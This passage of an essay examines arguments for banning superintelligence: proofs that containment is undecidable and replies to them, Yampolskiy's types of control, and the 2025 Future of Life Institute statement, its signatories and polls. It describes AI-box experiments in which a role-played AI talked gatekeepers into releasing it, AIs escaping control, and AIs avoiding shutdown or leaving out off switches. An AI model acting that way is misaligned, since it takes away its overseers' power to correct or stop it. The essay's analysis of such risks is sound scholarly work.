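3. Write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
4. T is an isolated calculation and harms nobody by itself. The new program therefore does harm if T finishes and no harm if T runs for ever.
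5. Give the new program to the harm-checker. If the answer is "harmful", T finishes. If the answer is "harmless", T runs for ever.
6. This works for every T, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to act as a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. Such a system could run the program in step 3. A safeguard that blocked a superintelligence whenever it would do harm, and only then, would have to include a perfect harm-checker.

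In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice had already proved a more general result, which covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The standard proof uses the same construction, a program that runs an arbitrary computation first and then performs the behaviour in question. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces this proof in an appendix.

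Alfonseca and colleagues point out that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it is superintelligent, so we may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived. Inspectors enforcing a ban would face the same limit, but a ban would still be possible because they would use a rough test, such as how much computing power went into training. People who check AI for safety could use rough tests too, and then it matters how rough the tests are and how much harm a mistake would do.

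### One program at a time

The Max Planck Society headlined its press release for the 2021 paper *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. That headline goes well beyond the theorem, according to *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have still proved particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, nobody can predict what every program will do, but every day engineers predict what particular programs will do.

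The checker in the theorem has to work on any program, including programs written to defeat it. Engineers who verify software have an easier task because they choose the program. They can write it so that a proof is feasible, and rewrite it if they can't find one. CSER mentions an operating system that researchers have proved to be correctly implemented. The best-known example of such software is seL4, the small core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires.

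A regulator could use the same method by refusing every program submitted without a proof of safety. It would turn away many harmless programs but would not approve any that broke the specification. This is consistent with Turing's theorem, which rules out only a checker that accepts every program that meets the specification and rejects every program that doesn't.

An example from the 2021 paper shows that particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved. A *busy beaver* is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, and no algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. The best known candidate with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote the paper, about 40 possible rivals remained because nobody had proved that they run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the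 Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem is still undecidable.

Yampolskiy accepts that simple AI can be safe in this sense. He writes that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and that people can verify it from its source code. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, and a computer can check them all.

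In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary model. But they argue that developers could build any number of provably aligned AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require every system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps. Companies would then have to design AI from the start so that its alignment could be proved, instead of training large models first and trying to work out afterwards what they have made, as they do now.

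Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They note that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence could not be so restricted, because its makers would write it in a general-purpose programming language, give it powerful sensors and ask it to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change. The programming language is not a serious obstacle, since seL4 is written mostly in C, which is just as general. The open-ended tasks are a better reason to doubt that a superintelligence could be verified. CSER replies that even these problems are not arbitrary, so an AI could solve them without running arbitrary programs. Similarly, people can carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they normally carry out only those they have a reason to.

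The physicist Matthew Fox disputes the proof on narrower grounds. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), he points out that Rice's theorem concerns only what a program computes, not how. Two programs can give identical answers while one briefly writes a dangerous secret into its memory, where an observer could read it. If containment also means not leaking secrets during the computation, Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable. Fox agrees that containment is undecidable as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, and he suspects that it is also undecidable under his own definition. His objection therefore removes one proof of impossibility but does not provide a way to contain a superintelligence.

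### What a safety proof would have to cover

Defenders of the impossibility argument can reply that a superintelligence would be nothing like the core of an operating system, where engineers prove things about code that stays the same. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus written with the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt, Yampolskiy (2023) objects that a superintelligence could reprogram itself or persuade people to reprogram it. A proof about the original code would then not apply to the code that was running.

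Designers might therefore require the system to prove that each new version of itself is safe. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider explains why that is difficult by imagining an AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that acts only when it can prove that the results will be good. It wants to build a more powerful successor. Since it can't foresee everything the successor will do, it would have to trust the successor's reasoning in general. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it could prove any statement, including false ones. Deep Thought 1.0 therefore couldn't prove that a successor's reasoning is always sound, even if the successor reasoned exactly as it did.

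Löb's theorem doesn't rule out narrower proofs. Deep Thought 1.0 might still prove that its successor will never change a particular piece of code. Mathematicians also work without a proof that their own methods are sound. But Haider describes a more practical problem, from work by Soares and colleagues on AI that doesn't care whether people switch it off. Although such a system has no reason to resist shutdown, it also has no reason to put any effort into giving its successor an off switch.

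Another reply is that harm is hard to specify. A proof shows that a program meets a specification, which somebody has to write first. A programmer can write down exactly what an operating system should do with a file, but defining harm is much harder. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it is harm to insult people, lie to them or trespass on their property. Any action might hurt someone, so a machine that avoided every possible harm could do nothing. The 2021 proof assumes that harm has already been defined, so real safety inspectors would be worse off than the ones in the proof.

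A guarantee that the machine never connects to the internet would be easier to define, but it would not cover what people do after talking to the machine. Fox recounts five experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a chat window and another person played its gatekeeper. In three, Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out. A machine that never communicated with anyone would avoid this problem, but it would be useless.

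Finally, if only a superintelligence is clever enough to verify another one, people have to trust the verifier or build a third system to verify it, and so on. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with a cartoon in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier version of the paper. According to the caption, nobody can build an AI more powerful than number 4, so people will just have to take its word.

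This regress is less of a problem for formal proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A superintelligence might write a proof a million pages long, and a short program that people had read line by line could check every step. People would then have to trust only that program and the computer it ran on. But this helps only with claims that somebody has stated formally, so specifying harm is still difficult.

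The case for a permanent ban based on Turing's theorem also assumes that a superintelligence would be the kind of program nobody can verify, and that even a tiny chance of error is too much. Alfonseca and colleagues argue for the first premise but don't assert the second. They say that the error rate could at best be arbitrarily small, but never zero. Somebody might discover how to build a superintelligence that people can verify, and then the theorem, though still true, would no longer be a reason for a ban.

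### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy's second claim is that people can't have both complete control and complete safety. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under *explicit control*, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under *implicit control*, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
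- Under *aligned control*, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated control*, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

At each step down the list, the system relies more on its own judgement and less on the passenger's words. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity "is either protected or respected, but not both."

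Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox like "This sentence is false". An AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. He argues that the AI is uncontrolled either way.

The order "Disobey!" shows that no machine can carry out every sentence that has the form of an order, because obeying it would mean disobeying it. But people could still direct, correct or stop an AI. A soldier whose officer shouts "Disobey!" has not left the army's control, and an AI could answer that the order makes no sense and wait for another one.

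The highway example and Yampolskiy's point about malicious users are better objections to explicit control. The first shows that a machine that does exactly what it is told can be dangerous. The second is that if anyone can give the AI orders, some people will order it to do terrible things, and if the AI refuses, it is deciding which people to obey. This is a real problem, but it is about who should have control, and governments face versions of it with weapons and power stations.

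Yampolskiy's example of delegated control is Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us. Their values might be so different that the AI would have to replace or rewire present-day humans to satisfy them. They might even decide that nobody should have children, in which case humanity would die out.

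He also argues that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since otherwise it would be of little use. This is mistaken, because a doctor who wants the same thing as the patient, for the patient to get well, is still useful because the doctor knows more about medicine.

Yampolskiy says much less about implicit and aligned control. He treats them as compromises between the two extremes, which trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither. But aligned control is close to what most safety researchers are trying to achieve, so it is the case that most needs an argument. If the passenger in the third car says "No, keep driving" and the car drives on, the passenger is both reasonably safe and in control. One reader of von Wendt and Ellen's LessWrong summary of the paper complained that it gives no support for the claim that nothing between the extremes can work,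 and thought that most of the argument was about unusual meanings of words.

Yampolskiy allows that people could give up some capability for some control, and he writes that such a system could be very beneficial and present only a limited risk. He again objects that a limited risk isn't good enough.

In feedback that Ellen shared under the summary, Linda Linsefors thought the summary dwelt on some of the weakest parts of the paper and neglected the most important, such as the survey of impossibility results from other fields. One of these is a theorem from control theory, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that controls a system as well as possible must be a model of that system. People can't model a superintelligence, the argument goes, so they can't regulate one. But the theorem applies only to the best regulator. Ashby also observed that a regulator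 that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because if it removed every error it would have nothing left to respond to. A thermostat of this kind is a very crude model of a house and never holds the temperature exactly constant, but it still keeps the house warm.

If control and safety conflicted in every possible superintelligence, better engineering would not help, and a permanent ban would make sense. A convincing description of a system that stays both safe and correctable would refute the claim, even without any new technology.

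### The demand for a proof

Computer scientists normally find out whether a problem is solvable before putting much effort into solving it. Yampolskiy says nobody has done this for the control of AI. He found no mathematical proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem is solvable in principle. The researchers he surveyed who thought it was solvable mostly offered personal opinions, sometimes with a probability attached.

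He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who say they can control a superintelligence. According to von Wendt and Ellen's summary of his position, nobody has a working control mechanism that could scale to human-level AI and then to superintelligence, or even an idea for a prototype. Ideally, he wants a *constructive proof*, which would show both that such a mechanism is possible and how to build it. The mechanism would have to keep working as the AI improved itself, however intelligent it became.

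In Nautilus, Yampolskiy and Hunt write that controlling an AI would require people to explain its decisions, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. They say that people can't reliably do this even with current systems, and that people would have to be as intelligent as a superintelligence to predict exactly how it would reach its goals.

That last point is right about exact predictions, but safety may not require them. A beginner can't predict the next move of a chess program that plays better than any human, but can be sure the move will be legal if a simple program checks it against the rules before it reaches the board. The comparison helps only if the AI can't interfere with the checking program, and the real world has no complete set of rules to check against.

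The lack of a proof that superintelligence can be controlled is a good reason not to take anyone's confidence on trust, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes two opponents of the impossibility claim. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, writes that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be solvable within ten years or provably impossible, so early failures are weak evidence of difficulty. Yudkowsky writes that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute. He also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from not seeing how to do something.

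Yampolskiy says he wants to establish impossibility in the mathematical sense. In his introduction he says that the control problem is not solvable, but in the next paragraph he writes that "we currently do not know the status of the AI control problem". These claims conflict, and the second fits his evidence better. His theorems show that *perfect* checking, prediction or obedience is impossible. His broader claim that no adequate design exists relies on the fact that no one has found one so far.

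Yampolskiy could answer that uncertainty about control is enough to justify a ban. He and Hunt want AI companies to have to show that their products are safe, as drug companies already do. This is a strong argument for stopping now, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that control is impossible. But it supports a ban only until somebody proves that superintelligence is safe. If Yampolskiy is right, nobody ever will and the ban will be permanent in practice, but a single discovery could end it if he is wrong.

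Yampolskiy's demand that a control mechanism scale without limit is harder to justify. Engineers only have to show that a bridge will carry a certain weight. A proof that a control method works up to a given level of intelligence would be extremely valuable, and governments could forbid anything beyond that level. He replies that technology keeps advancing, so people will eventually have to face the hardest case. That is true only if nobody can enforce the limit, which would also be a problem for his ban.

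### How much error is acceptable

Alfonseca believes that people could not fully control even an AI of human ability. According to Yuan (2021), he asks whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It isn't, but societies get by with imperfect control because one uncontrolled person can rarely do unlimited damage, whereas a superintelligence might.

Imperfect control would also have to last. Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that people should count the risk in every decade of a future that could last billions of years. Suppose that a superintelligence has a 0.1% chance each year of escaping control disastrously. The chance of avoiding disaster for a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Over a thousand years it falls to about 37%, and over a long enough period disaster is almost certain. This is probably the best reason to conclude that if superintelligence can never be perfectly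 safe, it should never be built.

But the calculation assumes the yearly risk stays the same. If it started at 0.1% and halved every year as people improved their safeguards, the total risk would never reach 0.2%. Impossibility theorems don't show whether the risk would fall like this. Yampolskiy expects it to rise, because he thinks control becomes harder as AI becomes more capable.

Hunt takes the strictest view of small risks. In his Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he cites Yampolskiy's 2022 paper and writes that "We now know there is no solution" to the control problem. He argues that any safeguard would work only with some probability, and that a superintelligence would find the smallest hole. He concludes that work on "safer AI" encourages companies to continue in the hope that somebody will solve the problem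 in time.

Hunt put this to Leike, then at OpenAI, who answered that nothing in the real world is perfect, but some things are good enough and others aren't. Leike added that where the bar should be depends on how the technology develops. This standard is reasonable, but it lets the people building the technology judge whether they have met it.

Hunt asks for a worldwide pause in frontier development while people debate AI safety, and the Nautilus essay also ends with a call to pause. This conclusion is surprisingly modest, because if no solution exists, debate won't produce one and the pause should be permanent.

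Yampolskiy has been less absolute than Hunt about research. He told Hunt that safety work might raise the chance of an aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which would be better than nothing. Hunt thought one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. Since Yampolskiy gave a 1% chance, he does not regard controllable AI as mathematically impossible. According to von Wendt and Ellen's summary, the 2022 paper recommended considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, along with more funding for safety research. By 2026, according to The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*, Yampolskiy wanted a permanent ban on general superintelligence but still supported narrow AI tools that solve specific problems.

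Haider accepts most of the same impossibility results, including the "Disobey!" paradox and the halting proof, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Haider defines complete control as predicting everything an AI will do and ensuring that it is safe in every possible situation. Because nobody can achieve that, Haider argues, researchers should stop trying and spend their time and money on reducing the risk to a manageable level. They could monitor running systems, keep people involved in important decisions, and use formal verification where it gives at least partial assurance. Haider hopes that early warnings will discourage a rush to build superintelligence, but does not call for a ban.

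This is sensible advice for any system whose failures people can survive and correct. For a superintelligence, it depends on noticing a dangerous change in behaviour in time to act, and MIRI's single-attempt argument is that people may not have that time. Haider doesn't explain how the risk would become manageable in that case.

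## The 2025 statement calling for a conditional ban

The October 2025 statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be built safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. A person can sign the statement without deciding whether MIRI or Yampolskiy is right about control.

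The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), gives its reasons in a short preamble. It grants that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, but notes that many leading companies also aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. People worry that they might become economically obsolete, lose power over their own affairs, and lose freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. They also worry that national security might suffer and that humanity might even die out. FLI's stated purpose is to create *common knowledge* of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it too, so a legislator who has worried in private learns that others share her concern.

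The preamble doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms is or explain how an AI system would come to cause them. It doesn't mention training, hidden goals or first critical tries, or define "safely", "consensus" or "buy-in". It defines only superintelligence, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is a higher threshold than *most* cognitive tasks, the wording in FLI's press release, and is closer to MIRI's definition.

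### Safety first, and then consent

FLI did not explain how the worries support the demand, but readers can reconstruct the argument fairly easily from the two conditions and the comments that signatories added.

Part of the argument is that the burden of proof lies with the companies that want to build superintelligence. It could do enormous and perhaps irreversible harm to people who had no part in building it, and anyone who wants to expose others to such a risk should first have to show that it is acceptable. The companies have not shown this, so they should not build it yet. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the US National Security Council, writes in Hardin's announcement that until developers and their funders know the technology cannot escape human control, "it must not be unleashed".

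Lord Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, illustrates the point with the first atomic bomb test. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), he recalls that some of the scientists feared the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He writes that leading AI scientists now report the opposite result, because they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people. The first condition would be hard to meet because nobody has a theory of AI systems' goals comparable to the theory of nuclear reactions that the physicists could apply to air.

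This argument relies on much weaker assumptions than MIRI's. A person could accept it while thinking that extinction is unlikely, or having no idea how likely it is. But it doesn't specify how safe a superintelligence must be. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for a very low risk. Bengio wants AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", through misalignment or misuse, before anyone advances to superintelligence. That standard is so strict that ordinary tools such as kitchen knives would fail it. Delay may also lead to deaths that a superintelligence would have prevented by curing diseases sooner, and the statement gives no way to weigh those deaths against the risk.

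The other part of the argument is that a change this large needs the consent of the people who will live with it. Someone who dislikes smartphones can mostly avoid buying one, but nobody could opt out of an economy in which machines did every job better than people. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complains in Hardin's announcement that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

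The consent argument would support a ban even if researchers solved alignment. If a company could prove that its superintelligence would always do what its owners wanted, they would not have to fear it turning on them, but most of the concerns listed in the preamble would remain. Workers could still lose their livelihoods and with them their bargaining power. A government could use the system to watch everybody, and whoever owned it might become more powerful than any state. Alignment could make some of these problems worse, since a perfectly obedient machine is more useful to a tyrant than an unreliable one. If the system did what humanity as a whole wanted, most people might well agree to it, but the consent argument would still require asking them.

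Soares supports the statement but rejects its condition of public buy-in. In a comment reproduced in the LessWrong post *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, he writes that "Progress shouldn't be subjected to a public veto" and that leaders who understand the situation may have to act boldly without public buy-in. A reader of thezvi's post objects more strongly that no technology has ever met both of the statement's conditions. The reader says people panicked about everything from the printing press to mobile phones and would have stopped all of it.

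This is a good objection to requiring consent for every new technology. Supporters can answer that people could not undo superintelligence, whereas societies accepted cars before they had seat belts, saw what went wrong, and changed the rules. But that answer relies partly on the argument about safety. If people could correct the effects of superintelligence as gradually as they did those of cars, there would be much less reason to ask everyone beforehand.

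Good marketing can also produce consent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembers hearing at the company that it needed to "sell the public on AGI", since people would otherwise be angry and not let OpenAI build it. His colleagues evidently took public opinion seriously as an obstacle. It is unclear whether consent won through a sales campaign would count as the buy-in that FLI has in mind.

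### Who signed

The organisers collected their first signatures privately, and *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* says its writer had been circulating the text in secret for months. When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the statement on 22 October 2025, it had more than 700 signatories, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). FLI announced more than 15,000 that evening. FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports a total of almost 65,000 by the end of the month. A count of 71,390 on the statement's own page included 5,000 from a petition with the same text by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters that FLI updated after 24 March 2026 shows 134,015.

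FLI says it verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review the entries, so bots probably don't account for much of the total. But petition signers are self-selected, so the total is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks.

The range of signatories is more informative. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes including Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. The papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, two prominent American evangelicals, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did the AI researchers Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew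 Yao. FLI's newsletter lists eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories.

Tegmark writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he personally offered the statement to the chief executives of all the American frontier AI companies and that none signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which did not call on them to stop anything.

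Tegmark concludes that the statement separates two camps. One thinks competition, weak regulation or China will bring about superintelligence anyway, so careful people should build it first. The other says not to race. Some safety researchers who commented on the LessWrong version of Tegmark's post did not see themselves as belonging to either camp. One wants to try for global coordination but also prepare for a world without it, and thinks a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop alone. That person could consistently sign, since a prohibition would stop everyone. Another disagreed with the statement and declined to sign, but encouraged OpenAI employees who wanted to sign to do so, and didn't expect it to hurt their careers.

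Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, signed the statement. According to thezvi, who collects signatories' comments, Soares would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel with allies over small differences. Yudkowsky, Bourgon and Yampolskiy are not among the signatories that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) names in its announcement and newsletter, but these name only some of the better-known ones. The list of endorsers accompanying FLI's *New Poll* (2026) shows that Bourgon and Yampolskiy endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, a wider set of principles that includes a ban on superintelligence with nearly the same conditions. Yampolskiy gives up nothing by endorsing a conditional ban, because he expects that nobody will ever meet the first condition.

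### One sentence, several bans

Signatories can add comments of up to 600 characters beside their names, and these comments and their articles show that they don't all interpret the statement the same way. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Sydney, calls it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban" in an article that Asia Times republished, and contrasts it with the temporary pause that FLI wanted in 2023. Russell sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The blog post *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* describes it as a call for a pause, although the couple who wrote the post had held off supporting earlier calls for one.

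People could describe the same rule as a safety requirement if they expect researchers to meet its conditions within a few years, or as a ban if they expect that to take a century.

The signatories also disagree about whether humanity should ever build superintelligence. Bengio writes of what people must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to regard it as a goal. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, calls creating such machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". The actor Stephen Fry writes that superintelligence would by definition be a power "that we could neither understand nor control". On that definition nobody could ever meet the first condition, so Fry has in effect signed a permanent ban. This disagreement would matter a great deal if scientists announced the consensus that the first condition requires, but it doesn't matter until then.

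It is even less clear what companies would have to stop doing now. Williams writes that she and the others called for "superintelligence research to stop", which could cover much of what the largest AI companies do. On thezvi's reading, the signatories object only to actions that have a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence, so companies could keep building ordinary AI. He adds that most of the statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence in the next few years, and that if they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect anyone for some time.

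Some signatories think the conditions are too weak. One of them, Tsvi, hesitated because the wording seemed to imply that building superhuman AI would be fine once there was some consensus and public buy-in. He believes it would be too dangerous even in many of those circumstances, but signed because he technically agreed with the words. The wording is compatible with his view, because a prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions are met may continue after they are met.

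Soares has a related objection to the first condition. A consensus is only as reliable as the field that reaches it, and he again compares AI researchers to medieval alchemists. His view is therefore stricter than the statement on science, since he would want the scientists to be right as well as in agreement. It is less strict on public support, which he might not wait for if the scientists were right.

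### What the polls found

FLI released a poll alongside the statement. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The results in the polling firm's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), are more complicated. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

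Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the statement's definition. The figures below show their views on whether to develop it. The two marked "about" come from subtracting one published figure from another.

| View of superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
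| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | about 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

The 64% is the sum of the first two rows. Only about a third of Americans chose the conditional position that the headline figure seems to describe, and nearly as many wanted a permanent ban. It is fair to add the two groups together to count who opposes building superintelligence today. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) mentions both groups, but FLI's press release did not mention the one that wanted a permanent ban.

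Tegmark overstates the results further when he claims in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He gets 95% by counting everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including the undecided and those who would leave development to normal business.

The table is also relevant to the consent argument, because the second group's consent depends on safety. If scientists proved superintelligence safe and these people meant what they said, about half of the public would favour building it, some would be unsure, and 30% would still be against it. Much of the present opposition might disappear, though strong buy-in would not follow automatically.

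The same survey has a second 64% figure, the share of respondents who supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. More people, 73%, supported slow and heavily regulated development, and 12% opposed it. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support incompatible approaches. Among those who knew least about AI, 39% supported unrestricted development, yet an immediate pause was that group's second most popular approach.

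FLI emphasises that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do, and 72% of the high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of the low scorers. But two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and that it can already act to avoid being shut down, so the score partly measures whether someone already believes alarming things about AI. Respondents who wanted development to continue were unusually likely to rate their own knowledge as advanced or expert.

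The description may have influenced people too. It gave a balanced mention of enormous benefits and extreme risks, but it also included the claim that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks, and it left out that other researchers disagree. Most respondents had probably never considered the question before, and opinions formed during a survey can change easily.

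FLI's later poll, of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, was worded more like the statement. Pollsters asked whether governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. 69% agreed and 9% disagreed, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. This doesn't show that opposition grew after October, because the earlier poll used a different question and a different population. People also tend to agree with a statement when a pollster offers no alternative.

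Wording also made a large difference in earlier polls. In 2023, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine. In another poll that year, 72% of Americans said yes when asked whether they would prefer to slow AI down.

Surveys that FLI did not commission also find more worry than hope, though by smaller margins. FLI's summary cites a Quinnipiac University poll of April 2025 in which 44% expected AI to do more harm than good and 38% expected the reverse. In a YouGov poll the month before, 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race, but 66% in the Bryson Gillette survey rated possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. These two figures are compatible, since a person can consider possible extinction a good reason to stop without expecting it to happen.

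The polls support Aguirre's complaint that the companies don't have the public's agreement, but they are much weaker evidence that Americans have considered a prohibition and want one. Two-thirds of the October respondents expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway.

### Objections to the statement

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, called the statement counterproductive and silly, according to thezvi. His main complaint is that signing it feels good only because it doesn't say how anyone would carry out the ban. He argues that somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless there is global coordination. But he fears that enough coordination to prevent this would create an organisation with almost unchecked power, which he thinks would be worse. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and described the statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

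Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had worked out the legal definition of a child or of labour. Ball answered that laws against child labour are far easier to implement. Another difference follows from MIRI's argument. A legislature that set the working age too low could raise it the following year, but one that set the limit for dangerous AI in the wrong place might not get another chance. Tegmark is right that a demand can come before its definitions, but the definitions matter more for AI than they did for child labour, which gives lawmakers a reason to set the limit cautiously.

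The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements more generally, arguing that they let people find out that others share their concern and that specific plans can come afterwards. Others rejected the choice that Ball offered. Simeon pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without concentrating power in a single body. thezvi doubted that Ball had listed all the options, and even if Ball had, thezvi couldn't see why anyone would choose to build a superintelligence at the first opportunity.

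Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to waiting for proof of safety because he couldn't see how existing research would continue in the meantime. Kokotajlo was surprised, since he assumed the conditions were meant to win over people like Ball.

Ball's point sounds odd, but it has merit. A permanent ban can be a moral declaration, like opposition to slavery, whereas a conditional ban needs somebody to decide whether researchers have met the condition and what they may do until then. If researchers can learn how to make AI safe only by experimenting on more and more capable systems, a ban that stopped those experiments would also keep them from showing that AI is safe. How serious this problem is depends on how much research the ban would stop, and signatories differ on that. On thezvi's narrow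 reading, nearly all present research could continue. Williams says superintelligence research has to stop, which might end quite a lot of present research.

The statement also doesn't specify who would judge that a consensus exists, or whose buy-in counts. FLI's poll suggests whom Americans might prefer. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, they ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations highest, and the companies fourth. But FLI did not poll people in Nigeria or Indonesia, whom a superintelligence built in California would also affect.

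*Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by Ishual and others, answers a similar objection to a different statement, which they had been circulating among alignment researchers. They argue that every ban has a default way to end, in which scientists come to agree that it is no longer necessary, the public comes to agree too, and someone argues successfully for repeal. They admit that this can take too long, citing nuclear power and American drug regulation. This account of how laws change is realistic, but it leaves the decision to ordinary politics, in which AI companies can lobby. A ban might then outlast the need for it, or end before there was real consensus.

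It is unclear whether such statements achieve anything. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* points out that FLI's 2023 letter made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace. thezvi thinks the letter did harm, because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they all wanted an immediate pause. He declined to sign it but was glad at the time that it existed, and he now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He signed the 2025 statement partly because it doesn't ask for an immediate pause. Legislators in London and Washington introduced their bills within a year of the 2025 statement, though the accidents of summer 2026 may have influenced them more than the signatures did.

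## The security case for a ban, and the case for building tools instead

The 2025 statement lists national security as one worry among several, but for ControlAI it is the main reason for a ban. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence could overpower the security forces of any government, including that of the country that built it. He therefore wants states to make preventing superintelligence part of their national security policy, much as they have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

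### A threat to the country that builds it

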